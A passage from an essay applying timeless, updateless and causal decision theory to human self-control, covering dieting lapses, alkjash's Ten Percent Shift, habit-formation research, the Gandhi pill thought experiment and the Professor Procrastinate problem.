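Another reader liked the weaker claim, but guessed that for them the shift from one act was closer to one percent than ten. A shift that small might have been enough for Mowshowitz on his 200 walks home, but it doesn't help someone who discounts the future steeply. If "more likely" means that tonight's choice changes tomorrow's habits or mood, a causal decision theorist already counts that effect.

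Claiming less doesn't necessarily prevent a cascade either. The dieter thought in probabilities from the start, and one lapse still stopped her. To stay above the threshold after lapsing on the first evening, she would have had to begin just over 97% sure that she was reliable.

### Lapses on unusual evenings

A defender of the original method can discount some lapses. If the dieter eats a whole cake on the evening after a funeral, her computation had an input that it rarely gets, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary Fridays. If even a reliable dieter gives in on 50% of such evenings, and an unreliable one on 60%, this lapse lowers her expectation only from 0.90 to 0.89, and she goes back to refusing. Marlatt's model also suggests that she is less likely to give up if she blames the situation.

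This reply means the method covers fewer situations. If an evening after a funeral is so different that her lapse doesn't count against ordinary evenings, then refusing on an ordinary evening didn't commit her to refusing after a funeral. She needs a separate decision for each kind of evening, and she has none to rely on when a new kind comes up. As alkjash pointed out, a dieter consciously decides about only a small fraction of what she eats, so even a firm decision may not cover the handful of chips she eats while talking to someone. But eating those chips is only weak evidence of what she would have decided if she had thought about it.

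She will also be tempted to call an evening unusual just because she lapsed. She can guard against this by listing the exceptions beforehand, or by treating successes the same way. If she disregards a lapse because work was terrible, she also disregards an evening when she skipped dessert because the restaurant had run out.

### Planning for lapses

The dieter can also include lapses in her policy from the start, by deciding that if she ever eats a treat, she will refuse the next one. This is easiest to justify under UDT, because an updateless agent decides in advance what to do after a lapse and doesn't reconsider once it has happened. A timeless agent who updates on the lapse may take it as evidence that she will lapse again.

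Such a plan could stop one lapse from leading to more because it gives her two records to consider. After one lapse, she has broken her rule about treats but not her rule about recovering from lapses. If she judges the two separately, she can still be confident of refusing next time, which gives her a reason to think the diet is worth continuing. The separation is partly artificial, since an unreliable dieter probably recovers less reliably too, and she won't be able to maintain it after many lapses in a row.

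A reliable recovery makes lapsing attractive. If she is certain that her later selves will refuse whatever she does tonight, eating tonight is worth 5.59 to her and refusing is worth 4.92. The same will be true next Friday. She therefore has to attach a penalty to the lapse. Because she discounts tomorrow's penalty by half, it must be at least 1.34 when it arrives to offset the difference of 0.67.

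Mowshowitz's rule about his baseline worked a little like this. When his weight rose too far, he had to give up his larger meals, but he didn't conclude that he was a hopeless dieter. By the time he has to accept such a penalty, he has already eaten the treat, so skipping lunch is like drinking the toxin after the million dollars has arrived. Mowshowitz could do it, but he liked keeping rules, and people who don't may find it harder.

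## A habit that changes the person who keeps it

People who dislike keeping rules may come to mind it less with practice. If they do, someone three months into keeping a rule isn't quite the same person who adopted it. The blogger alkjash thought this made it hard for anyone to live by TDT. His post *TDT for Humans* appeared on LessWrong in February 2018, as day 19 of a thirty-part series called Hammertime. He starts with a simple version of the theory, in which every decision commits you to making the same one in all conceptually similar situations. He recommends trying this for a week, then explains why he couldn't live that way without deceiving himself more than he was willing to.

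### Three objections to living by TDT

According to alkjash, a person is about halfway between a single program and a loose group of "spirits" that take turns deciding. Each spirit looks after one basic need, such as hunger, friendship or curiosity, and only one or two are active at a time. The active one has limited control over the rest, which know and want different things. Two of his friends reliably bring out his spiteful side. He also once watched a whole season of *Game of Thrones* on a 13-hour flight and stayed spiteful for a day afterwards. He thinks this might not have happened if the airline had stocked more comedies.

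This goes further than Wei Dai's worry about the garlic bread. Dai's selves at least discount the future in the same way, but hunger and curiosity don't even share a decision procedure. If curiosity drives someone to resolve to diet, perhaps because she has just read an interesting book about it, her resolution may be weak evidence of what she will decide when hungry. It would be better to decide while hungry, as Mowshowitz did on his way to buy the garlic knots.

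Another problem is what alkjash calls conceptual gerrymandering. A person can make a problem look large or small by choosing where to draw its boundary, and someone who wants to escape a rule about "similar situations" will draw the boundary to suit herself. Stating the boundary clearly beforehand helps, but alkjash doubts that anyone can list all the variables that will matter. Even reading an article can change what he notices so much that situations he would once have called similar no longer seem similar.

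TDT has a partial answer to this. A dieter's decisions on two evenings can be instances of the same computation even if she describes the evenings differently. Suppose she eats dessert on Friday because it is a colleague's birthday and on Tuesday because it is raining. On both evenings, she looks for an excuse, finds one and eats. A timeless agent who knew this about herself would see that she was choosing whether to eat whenever she could find something unusual about the evening, which is nearly always. But she has to notice what she is doing, and wanting dessert makes that less likely.

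The last objection is that every act changes the brain that will make the next choice. alkjash had argued this a month earlier in *Magic Brain Juice*, named after an imaginary liquid that bathes whichever neural pathways an action uses. He marked the biology "citation needed". Acting one way makes it easier to act that way again, and can also change what a person values. In exposure therapy, patients overcome a fear by repeatedly facing what they are afraid of. alkjash thinks every voluntary act has a similar effect, including on aversions we would prefer to keep. Someone who works through dinner to finish a report may find it easier to work late next time, but also easier to leave her family to eat without her. One reader added that a bad enough experience makes a person less willing to try again.

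### The Ten Percent Shift

alkjash didn't give up on TDT, but proposed a weaker version, the Ten Percent Shift. It assumes that each time you make a choice, it gets 10% easier. In his example, going to the gym takes 100 units of willpower on the first day, 90 on the second, 80 on the third and so on. After ten days you have spent 500 units, and the habit is free for the rest of your life. He suggests imagining that you could trade five times the effort of a single visit for the results of going all year, and deciding whether to go today on that basis.

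The daily efforts actually add up to 550. He may have got 500 by multiplying ten days by an average of 50. A bigger problem is that taking off 10 units every day isn't the same as making each visit 10% easier than the last, which would never bring the effort to zero. alkjash also concedes that the effort would realistically fall to a positive constant instead of zero. The table shows how much this matters, using 10 units as an example of the permanent effort.

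| How the cost of a visit changes | Tenth visit | First ten visits | First 365 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Falls by 10 units each time, to zero** | 10 | 550 | 550 |
| **Falls by 10% each time** | 39 | 651 | 1,000 |
| **Part above 10 units falls by 10% each time** | 45 | 686 | 4,550 |
| **Never changes** | 100 | 1,000 | 36,500 |

alkjash says the exact numbers don't matter, and any of the first three patterns makes the year far cheaper than it would be without a habit. But if a small permanent cost remains, a year of daily visits takes about 45 times as much effort as the first visit. Someone who would accept the trade at five times the effort might reasonably refuse it at 45.

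*TDT for Humans* turns the shift into a rule that you should act as if each decision gave you 10% of the value of making the same decision indefinitely. One decision then counts as losing 10 pounds instead of Mowshowitz's 100, and you need ten in a row to get the full reward. The 10% now applies to benefit instead of effort, and these are different quantities. A visit to the gym can make the next one 10% easier without providing anything like 10% of a lifetime's fitness.

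He also thinks ten repetitions guard against his other two objections. By then you will have made the decision in many moods, so most of your spirits will probably have agreed to it, and you can safely commit yourself in any situation that lies between the ten you have dealt with. This is too hopeful, given his own claims. He says some spirits lie dormant for months or years, so they won't all appear within ten days. And if, as he also says, life varies in too many ways to track, a new evening will rarely lie between ten old ones in every respect.

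The shift also doesn't determine when she should begin. If she starts tomorrow, the effort will fall in the same way, and she will lose only one visit's benefit. A steep hyperbolic discounter halves the value of anything a day away, so tomorrow's 100 units of effort feel like 50 today. She waits, and the next day she has the same reason to wait again. TDT can help her. If she skips today, she will have built no habit by tomorrow, so she will be choosing in almost the same state. The same computation will probably return "skip", so she is choosing between starting now and perhaps never starting. A reader called Raemon suggested that not going is also a habit and gets easier with practice. If so, a causal theorist also has a reason to start today.

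Another reader of *Magic Brain Juice* had worked out a diet and a weightlifting programme, and had followed such plans for a week or three before stopping. The trouble came around the tenth session, when the habit should have become effortless. alkjash replied that the shift was mostly meant to get people started, by removing the fear that every session would be as hard as the first. Rough numbers are good enough for that. A third reader had done two hours of yoga-style exercise every other day for about seven years, then got fed up and stopped easily.

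### How long habits take to form

Psychologists have measured something close to what alkjash describes. Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers, most of them postgraduates, to choose a healthy act and perform it once a day for 84 days. Each act followed a fixed cue, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. Participants also rated statements such as "I do without thinking", which gave a score from 0 to 42 for how automatic the act had become. Lally and colleagues then tried to fit a curve to each person's scores:

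y = a − b · e^(−cx)

Here y is the score on day x, a is the level at which the score stops rising, b is how far below that level the score began, and c is how quickly it approaches that level. The curve fit well for 39 of the 82 participants who provided enough data. Those 39 took between 18 and 254 days to get 95% of the way to their final level. The longest of these times are extrapolations, since the study lasted only 84 days.

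On this curve, the remaining distance shrinks by the same percentage each day, much as the effort does in the second version of the Ten Percent Shift. At 10% a day, someone who began at zero would be 95% of the way there in about 28 days. The study's median was 66 days, or about 4.4% a day, and its extremes correspond to about 15% and 1.2% a day. So alkjash's figure is optimistic for most people but within the study's range. However, the questionnaire measured how automatic an act was, not how much effort it took, and a runner who puts on her shoes without thinking still has to make the effort to run.

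Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies with 2,601 participants and found only four that reported how long habits took to form. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In one of those four studies the median was 59 days, but only 23% of participants reached the threshold for having formed a habit. Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias. They also excluded studies of giving something up, so we can't learn from their results how long it takes to stop thinking about a food you have given up.

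Repetition may not be the main cause either. *(How) Does Affect Influence the Formation of Habits in Exercise?* followed adults in an exercise class and found that positive feelings predicted how automatic the exercise later became, while frequency of attendance did not. Participants came only seven times on average, which may have been too few to show an effect of repetition. Still, the finding would help explain the reader who gave up yoga after seven years.

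In 1890 William James argued that a habit needs uninterrupted practice. Lally and colleagues found that missing one opportunity to practice made no material difference. However, The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, noted that the amount of data made it hard to say clearly how consistent people must be. *Self-Efficacy in Habit Building* reports that pauses between repetitions had no influence on automaticity, which is some evidence against alkjash's view that daily habits are vastly easier to build than weekly ones. Longer gaps may matter more. A 2005 study of exercisers, which Lally and colleagues cite, counted only a whole missed week as a lapse and found that these lapses predicted worse attendance later. But loss of interest could explain both the missed weeks and the worse attendance.

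These findings should reassure anyone discouraged by a lapse, and they suggest that the ten decisions don't have to be consecutive. They also weaken the causal case for going to the gym tonight. If missing one visit only delays the habit by about a day, a causal theorist loses little by staying home, though she risks reasoning the same way tomorrow.

### When strength and tiredness are inputs

A defender of TDT can accept that people get stronger, more skilled or more tired, because a fixed rule can take these changes into account. Suppose someone takes up running and follows this table from the first day.

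| Tonight she is | If she can run for 5 minutes | If she can run for 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| **Rested** | Run 5 minutes, walk 15 | Run 30 minutes |
| **Tired** | Walk 20 minutes | Run 15 minutes |
| **Feverish** | Stay in bed | Stay in bed |

On a good evening in the first week, she runs for five minutes. Six months later, she runs for 30. Her behavior has changed, but she has followed the same rule throughout and never had to renew her resolution. The rule also covers tired evenings, when she runs for less time instead of skipping the run.

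Like Mowshowitz's rule about his baseline, the table is an algorithm, and choosing it is closer to UDT than to TDT. But she has to decide only once which table would be best to follow, and then she looks up the answer each evening. This preserves what attracted people to TDT, since a single decision covers many different evenings.

A fixed rule can take into account that practice makes later sessions easier. Suppose each visit to the gym is worth 40 units of effort to her, and the effort required starts at 100 units and falls by 10 with each visit until it reaches zero. If she compares only tonight's effort with tonight's benefit, she never goes. If she also counts the later visits that tonight's visit makes easier, she comes out ahead after 14 visits, so she should start if she expects to make at least that many. She can follow the same rule throughout, even as her ability changes. So alkjash's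 claim that acts change the person isn't enough to refute TDT when they change only what she can do or how hard it is. And because practice causes the later visits to be easier, CDT can recommend the same rule.

The method depends on her reading the inputs honestly, and she can easily feel tired when the alternative is a run. Mowshowitz had the advantage of an objective measurement from a bathroom scale. The discussion under *TDT for Humans* adds that the calculation must also include as an input that she currently has the willpower to think about the decision. Adding a row for evenings when she is too exhausted to consult the table wouldn't help, because she wouldn't read it then.

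alkjash's own advice partly addresses this. He suggests making conscious decisions that strengthen the spirits most willing to keep commitments, and practising predicting your own behaviour. Someone who becomes good at this is in effect her own Predictor, so her problems start to look like Newcomb's. She can also avoid writing a table that she won't follow. If she can foresee that she won't run for 15 minutes when tired, a walk may be a better entry.

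### Gandhi and the pills

A practice can also change what a person cares about. We could treat her values as one more input and add a row to the table for evenings when she no longer wants to be fit. To fill in that row, she has to decide whether to base it on her present values or the ones she will have by then, and her later self may not accept her decision. If the practice also changes how she makes decisions, she may not consult the table at all.

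Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) illustrates this with a series of offers to Gandhi. Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. But he accepts $1 million to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1%, because he would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone and could give the money to charity, perhaps saving lives. He then receives the same offer again.

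Gandhi might decide on reflection to take five pills and stop, because 95% of his original pacifism is the lowest level at which he can be sure of keeping to his ideals. But the Gandhi who then decides whether to take a sixth pill is already at 95%, and he cares a little less about pacifism. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous than he already is, he will go down to 90%, then lower still, until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

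Each successive version of Gandhi follows the same rule, to accept a further 5% change and no more. So keeping the same procedure doesn't protect Gandhi's values, and in this case it destroys them.

TDT could still help him stop, as it helped the television watcher stop after one episode. Suppose the original Gandhi takes five pills only because he correctly predicts that he will refuse the sixth. If 95%-Gandhi were going to accept it, the original would have foreseen this and refused every pill, so the charity would have received nothing. 95%-Gandhi would rather the charity had the $5 million, so he refuses the sixth pill.

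This works only if he does not treat the money as already settled and the pills do not change how he reasons. If each pill also made him 1% less willing to consider what an earlier self would have foreseen, the more pills he took, the less he could rely on this argument. The argument also fails if the original Gandhi took the first pill without thinking ahead, because then no benefit depended on his stopping.

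Alexander suggests that the original Gandhi choose a fixed stopping point and bind himself to it. He could swear an oath to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself to keep it, he could leave the things he valued most with a friend, who would destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander calls such a boundary a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people settle on an option because it stands out. The friend's threat works even if the pills have changed how Gandhi reasons, as long as he still cares about his possessions. This arrangement is much like a commitment contract. Beeminder later republished the essay on its blog as *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*.

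This kind of slide can also happen without a pill. Alexander describes playing the computer game *Civilization* when he has work in the morning and wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, he values the next ten minutes highly and thinks losing ten minutes of sleep won't matter, so he plays until 12:10. The same reasoning then takes him to 12:20, and eventually to sunrise. He recommends setting a limit early in the evening, and choosing midnight because it is a round number. When midnight comes, he can then compare stopping with giving up the only credible limit and probably playing all night. This is Ainslie's idea of a precedent, but Alexander adds that some precedents are easier to defend than others.

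Good habits may also need a limit set in advance. A runner who adds another weekly run every few months may come to care more about running and less about the evenings she used to spend with friends, and each addition will seem small to the person she has become. If she doesn't want to change in this way, she can set a limit of four runs a week before she starts.

### Choosing for a self with different values

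A person often wants her values to change. She may take up running partly because she hopes to come to love it. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew treats a person's past, present and future selves somewhat like members of a group, and argues that she should make such choices using a weighted average of their utilities.

Suppose an evening run is worth 2 to her now and an evening at home is worth 6. If she runs for a year, she will come to value a run at 8. If she stays at home, her values won't change. Let w be the weight she gives her later self and 1 − w the weight she gives her present self, ignoring her past selves for simplicity. Running then scores 2 × (1 − w) + 8 × w, or 2 + 6w, and staying at home scores 6. She should take up running if w is more than two-thirds.

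Such an average could supply the utilities in TDT's formula, which otherwise come from whoever is choosing. She would use TDT to work out which outcomes depend on her decision, and Pettigrew's method to value them.

However, the same method also gives weight to later selves whom the present self finds appalling. If Gandhi took every pill, he might become someone who greatly enjoyed killing. As long as Gandhi gives that later self any weight, a strong enough enthusiasm for murder would outweigh his present horror of it. He could give the murderer no weight at all, but then he would be using his present values to decide which of his later selves count. By the same reasoning, someone who dislikes running could ignore the later self who would love it, and stay at home.

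## Professor Procrastinate: accepting a task one may not finish

Anyone who agrees to do a job next month is relying on their future self to do it. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, gave the best-known example of how this can go wrong. An editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a friend's new book. In Baker's retelling in *Knowing Yourself*, the friend thinks clearly but writes obscurely, and the professor could explain things in the book that other reviewers would miss. But the professor knows that if he accepts, he will keep putting the review off and never write it, even though nothing would stop him from doing so. That would be the worst outcome. If he declines, someone less suitable will write the review.

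Suppose accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing it is worth 0. Let p be the probability that Professor Procrastinate writes the review if he accepts. Accepting then has an expected value of 10p, so he should accept only if p is above 0.6. If p is 0.3, accepting has an expected value of 3, and he should decline. This calculation would settle the question if p were outside his control, like the chance of rain, but he decides whether to write the review.

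### Actualism and possibilism

Actualists think he ought to decline, because what he ought to do depends on what he would actually do afterwards, and he wouldn't write the review. Possibilists think it depends on the best he could do. Since he could accept and write the review, they conclude that he ought to accept and that the low value of p is no excuse. CDT gives the actualists' answer here, because it treats a person's later acts as effects of the present one.

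The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives an example from Christopher Woodard about a woman who is afraid of flying. It would be best for her to buy a plane ticket and board the plane, but if she bought one she wouldn't board. Possibilism implies that she should buy the ticket anyway, which is hard to believe. Possibilists reply that people can have two kinds of obligation. The professor has an unconditional obligation to accept and write the review, and a conditional one to decline, given that he won't write it. That may be a fair description of his moral position, but the two obligations call for different answers, and he can only send the editor one.

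Actualism seems to excuse people too easily, since the professor escapes a duty just by being someone who would neglect it. The encyclopedia also describes a murderer who will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. According to actualists, he ought to kill the one person today.

Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, hold that the professor ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write the review. They think these two claims don't conflict, because each concerns a different set of options. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he wouldn't write it, so he would no longer have an obligation to decline. Baker tests this view with the case of a tennis player who has just lost a match and will hit his opponent if he goes over to shake hands. One guru tells him to walk away, and another tells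 him to shake hands peacefully. The gurus seem to disagree, but on Jackson and Pargetter's view both are right.

Securitism is an intermediate view, which Douglas Portmore has developed in most detail. Securitists think a person ought to follow the best course of action she can secure now. Cohen and Timmerman explain in *Probabilism* that a course of action is securable if the person can form an intention now that would lead to her carrying it out. If the professor's resolve would fade whatever he intended today, he ought to decline. But suppose he would lie when accepting, having already decided not to write the review, though he would write it if he sincerely decided to. Then he ought to accept and write it. He can't cite his failure as a reason to decline, because it would be part of what he is deciding now. Critics object that securitism still excuses people whose characters are so bad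 that they can't secure anything better.

### Why the review might not get written

TDT's recommendation also depends on which later acts the professor can settle now, and that depends on what produces those acts. He has to ask whether his failure to write would be an output of the computation he is running today.

Suppose that every evening Professor Procrastinate compares writing the review tonight with writing it tomorrow. He expects to write it tomorrow, a day's delay does no harm, and he would enjoy the evening off, so he waits. His preferences never change, and he could write it on any evening, but he never does.

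A causal theorist would have trouble with these evenings. If she expects to write tomorrow, she should wait. If she expects never to write unless she does it tonight, she should write tonight. But she will reason the same way tomorrow, so if she waits because she expects to write tomorrow, she will wait again tomorrow. And if she writes tonight because she expects that she otherwise never will, she is wrong, because she would have written tomorrow. A timeless agent avoids this problem because he treats the answer as the same on every evening and compares writing with never writing.

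He can use the same reasoning to answer the editor. He predicts whether he will write the review by running in advance the computation he would use to decide at his desk. If the result is "put it off", he declines and gets 6, whereas if it is "write", he accepts and gets 10. So he should accept and write the review. His record of procrastination is no reason to decline, because it only shows what he used to decide. But like Mowshowitz outside the pizza restaurant, he has to change his way of reasoning and then keep to the new one. TDT differs slightly from securitism here. An intention normally secures a later act by causing it, which the professor's intention can't do if he forgets it. The link TDT draws between his present and later decisions would survive his forgetting, provided that he worked the question out again in the same way.

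The evenings may differ in ways that affect what the professor should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice describes Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. Neighbouring settings feel the same to him, so he always prefers to go up, and he ends in excruciating pain. If he has to give the same answer every week, he should stay at 0, although he could have had some of the money for no noticeable discomfort. Similarly, if the professor has to give the same answer every evening, he should write tonight, although he could safely start next week. To do better, he needs a rule that names a date, such as 1 March, and he must not start comparing that date with 2 March when it comes.

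Another possibility is that his preferences will have shifted. When the invitation arrives, the work is three months away and he hardly minds it. When the evening comes, he would rather rest, much as the hyperbolic dieter would rather have the treat once it is in front of her. His later self then puts different utilities into TDT's formula. If the professor decides today to write the review, he learns what his computation returns with today's utilities, but not what it will return with the later ones. He can settle only whether to accept today, so he has to estimate p and decline if it is below 0.6.

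As with the television watcher, there is a partial exception. If the professor's later self would still rather have accepted and written the review than have declined, he has a reason to write it, as long as he doesn't treat the acceptance as settled. But his later self has to draw that conclusion, and today's self can only guess whether he will, since someone who dreads an evening's work may well wish he had declined.

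The professor might also decide to write but be unable to, perhaps because he catches flu or can't concentrate. The computation returns "write" every evening, but no review appears, just as a cosmic ray can make a calculator show the wrong product. Resolving more firmly wouldn't make flu less likely, so he should consider this risk when deciding whether to accept. If the risk is 30% and he would otherwise write the review, accepting is worth 7, and he should accept. If the risk is 50%, accepting is worth 5, and he should decline.

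Lapses in concentration are harder to classify than flu. A man with a migraine can't read, but a man who checks the news every four minutes is partly choosing his distraction. Akrasia is also hard to classify. The professor might sit down, conclude that he should write, and then play online chess instead. He plays intentionally, but he hasn't acted on his decision to write.

Baker suggests treating self-control as an imperfect skill, like hitting a bull's-eye. A darts player is free to aim as well as she can, but hits the bull's-eye only some of the time. On this model, the professor's decision determines whether he tries to write, and he has to estimate how often trying works. Baker admits that this changes the ordinary idea of freedom, on which people either can do something or can't. He still thinks society can reasonably blame people who had a fair chance of resisting a temptation, because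 blame encourages them to get better at resisting.

So the professor's decision today determines whether he writes the review only if any later procrastination would come from the same reasoning he is using now. If his preferences will have changed or he will be unable to work, he has to predict whether he will write it, as he would for anyone else.

### Seven unwritten reviews

Suppose he has accepted ten reviews and written three. He has now changed the reasoning that made him wait until tomorrow. Assume that with this change he would have written every review he missed because of that reasoning, but none he missed because his preferences shifted or he fell ill. The table shows what he should tell the editor.

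| Failures due to his reasoning | Chance of writing this review | Value of accepting | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 7 | 1.0 | 10 | Accept |
| 5 of 7 | 0.8 | 8 | Accept |
| 2 of 7 | 0.5 | 5 | Decline |
| None | 0.3 | 3 | Decline |

He should accept if at least four of the seven failures came from his reasoning. With three, the two answers are equally good.

Suppose that only two of his seven failures were due to his reasoning, but he has been reading about TDT and attributes all seven to his reasoning. He accepts, thinking accepting is worth 10 when it is worth 5, and his friend's book has an even chance of getting no review. He makes the opposite mistake if five of the failures were due to his reasoning but he blames all seven on illness and changing moods. He then puts his chance of writing the review at 0.3 and declines, which gives him 6 when accepting was worth 8.

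The second professor is less likely to discover his mistake. The overconfident one will find out when the deadline passes, but the one who declines never learns whether he would have written the review. If he declines every invitation, in twenty years his record will still be three out of ten.

Both mistakes are tempting, because it is flattering to blame one's failures on errors of reasoning that a clever person can quickly correct, and comforting to blame them on bad luck. The professor could get some evidence by trying to write the first page before he replies to the editor. If he thinks that tomorrow would do just as well, he hasn't changed his reasoning as much as he supposed. If he writes the page, that is mildly encouraging, but it is only weak evidence of how he will feel in three months and no evidence of whether he will catch flu.

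The professor can't assume he will keep reasoning as he does today. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that FDT assumes an agent is certain that she follows FDT, and holds this fixed whatever act she is considering. But one of the main things the professor needs to know is whether he will still be following his new way of reasoning in March.

### Deciding and predicting

The professor has to predict his own behaviour in order to decide, and some philosophers find this suspicious. They think deciding and predicting belong to separate points of view, so a person who takes a prediction about herself into account no longer treats her future as up to her. Hieronymi (2026) rejects this view in *Prediction and Decision*.

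Hieronymi distinguishes predicting from deciding by the questions they answer. A player who predicts that she will lose a match relies on evidence, such as her opponent's skill. A player who decides to lose relies on what she takes to count in favour of losing. However confident the first player is, she hasn't decided to lose. But she might then decide to throw the match because she expects to lose anyway and wants to save her energy. In the same way, someone might become a whistle-blower partly because she is sure that her resolve will hold. Hieronymi argues that if people can use evidence of their own strength when deciding, there is nothing wrong in principle with using evidence of their weakness.

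A person can even be certain of a decision before making it. In one of Hieronymi's examples, a woman's best friend assures her that she will adopt a child. The woman believes this, although she doesn't yet see the reasons the way her friend expects she will. As she slowly comes to see them that way, she doesn't need to forget the prediction, which looks more and more accurate to her.

According to Hieronymi, the professor's real problem is that he predicts he will do something other than what he would have himself do. He can't count on his later self, which she considers a familiar kind of weakness of will. She thinks he should look for a strategy that would get the review written, such as a side bet, and decline if he can't find one. Simply resolving harder would be irresponsible, because his friend would suffer if he failed.

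This assumes his prediction is honest, but a confident prediction of failure can be an excuse. Hieronymi discusses an example from Stephen White in which Pierre has learned a friend's embarrassing secret. He is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one sooner or later, so he decides he may as well reveal it now, when it will make him popular. White also imagines someone whose doctor has put him on a strict diet. He has never been good at keeping diets, so he sees little point in turning down extra-cheese pizza at lunch.

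In another version, Pierre reveals the secret now because he expects he would otherwise do so later, when it would hurt his friend more. This seems acceptable, though he makes the same prediction as in the first version. White explains the difference by a rule against opportunism, which says that people shouldn't use their expected failings to get benefits they would have to give up if they were more reliable. Hieronymi holds a similar view, that someone choosing a second-best plan should still be guided by the reasons she would want to act on if she could trust herself.

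The professor passes this test if he declines because his friend deserves a review. He fails it if he has already accepted and tells himself tonight that he may as well go to a party because he will never finish the review. TDT gives him a further reason to distrust this argument, because if he would reason the same way every evening, the excuse itself makes the forecast true.

A confident forecast of success can be wishful. Hieronymi mentions Jean-Paul Sartre's gambler, who treats his decision to stop gambling as if it settled the future without further effort. Someone who uses TDT to keep resolutions can easily do the same by telling himself that he has now decided for every evening. Hieronymi thinks people can normally go straight from their reasons for doing something to expecting that they will do it, until they turn out to be wrong. The professor has been wrong seven times. He could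 ask what odds he would give a colleague with the same record and the same resolution, and he should be able to say why if he gives himself better ones.

### When a prediction makes itself true

*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a LessWrong post about logical decision theory (a family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT), argues that deciding and predicting are equivalent for an agent without akrasia. An agent who models herself well enough to predict her own act has to go through the reasoning that leads to it, and by the end she has decided. Conversely, once she has decided, she has correctly predicted her act, because she does what she decides to do.

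When a decision and a prediction support each other, the post calls the pair a fixed point. There can be several. For example, if you think you are competent, you may put in the effort that makes you competent, but if you think you aren't, you may not try. Either belief can turn out true, so the post recommends choosing the most productive one. It also concludes that akrasia should not exist in someone who can predict herself well enough.

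A reader replied that someone who knows what she will do can still suffer from akrasia, by wishing that she would do something else. Another compared a person to two agents in one skull, one that writes blog posts about what it wants to do and one that likes lying in bed and has at least some control over the body. Predicting this behavior doesn't prevent it. When somebody answered that a correct algorithm would by definition choose the best act, someone else asked how an algorithm could turn two agents into one.

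The readers are right about anyone who doesn't always do what he decides. The professor can decide to write the review and also predict, correctly, that he probably won't. He shouldn't raise his estimate of the chance that he'll write it to match his decision, because the estimate also has to account for what happens afterwards, including his later preferences, his health and his habit of playing chess.

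His confidence may still affect his chances. Suppose his chance of writing the review is 0.2 + 0.5b, where b is how likely he thinks he is to write it. His chance is then 0.2 if he is certain he will fail and 0.7 if he is certain he will succeed. Both beliefs are wrong, and the only accurate one is 0.4, since 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. At 0.4, accepting is worth 4, so he should decline and get 6. But if he could make himself certain of success, accepting would be worth 7. He would then do better by following the post's advice to choose the most productive belief, although he would be badly overconfident.

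Being certain of success is less useful to him if he can also get help. Suppose he could promise drafts to a strict colleague. The embarrassment and inconvenience would reduce the value of accepting by 1, but his chance of writing the review would rise to 0.9 whatever he believed. Accepting on those terms is worth 8, and with an accurate forecast he can see that this is better than declining. If he were certain of success, he would expect to get 10 without his colleague, so he wouldn't ask her.

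## The reply that timeless theories are not meant to describe change

Professor Procrastinate needs to know how he will reason in March, and he can't learn this from TDT. Its defenders can answer that the theory was never meant to provide this. Gordon Seidoh Worley raised a similar worry in October 2018, in the comments on Chris Leong's post *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories*. He got roughly this answer and accepted it, perhaps too quickly.

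### Two doubts

Leong agreed that timeless theories solve more problems than CDT does, but he wondered what an agent gives up by adopting one. For any algorithm, somebody could set up a situation that punishes it. Defenders usually dismiss such situations as unfair. Leong replied that the universe is often unfair, and that milder cases are plausible. An agent can benefit from being easy to predict, for instance, and he could even imagine agents that wanted to eliminate anyone they couldn't predict. He also thought that imperfect predictors would be far more common than perfect ones, and that they would predict some algorithms better than others.

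Suppose the Predictor in Newcomb's problem is right about simple minds 99% of the time but about complicated ones only 60% of the time. Someone who takes only box B without thinking can expect $990,000, while someone who does so after a long chain of reasoning can expect $600,000. The second person is still right to take one box, since she could expect only $401,000 from taking both, but she would do better if she were simpler. If being simple cost her $1,000 on every ordinary decision, it would be worthwhile as long as she made fewer than 390 of those decisions for each game with the Predictor.

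Yudkowsky sets such cases aside. He defends TDT on problems he calls decision-determined, in which the outcome may depend on what sort of choice an agent makes but on nothing else about her. He points out that Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem breaks this condition, because Nozick's predictor leaves box B empty for anyone it expects to decide by tossing a coin. Leong's cases break it too, so they don't show that TDT gives wrong answers to the problems Yudkowsky had in mind. But they raise the question of how many real-life problems are decision-determined. Some may not be, since a manager may trust an employee who starts every task on the day she gets it more than one who works out the best starting date each time, even if both always finish on time.

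Worley worried about the agent instead. Real agents have limited information and limited time to think, and he expected them to revise how they decide as they learn. He feared that timelessness was a kind of trap, which works well on some problems but not in general. He foresaw the reply that real agents could approximate an idealised theory, but doubted that the approximations would do what we want, because they would aim at something no real agent can reach.

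Leong answered that "timeless" doesn't refer to limits on computation, and that approximating an ideal is the intention. He then asked Worley to say more about how the approximations might fail. Worley replied that he had been confused about the word, that he no longer had reasons for concern, and that timelessness now seemed to aim in the right direction. Leong's correction about the word ended the discussion, and neither of them examined the point about approximation.

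### What "timeless" means

Leong said that timeless theories get their name because they calculate what a theoretical agent at the start of time would precommit to doing in the current situation. This describes UDT well, but not TDT. An agent at the start of time would commit to paying in counterfactual mugging, whereas a TDT agent refuses once it has seen heads. In the same comment, Leong corrected an earlier one in which he had mixed up the two theories.

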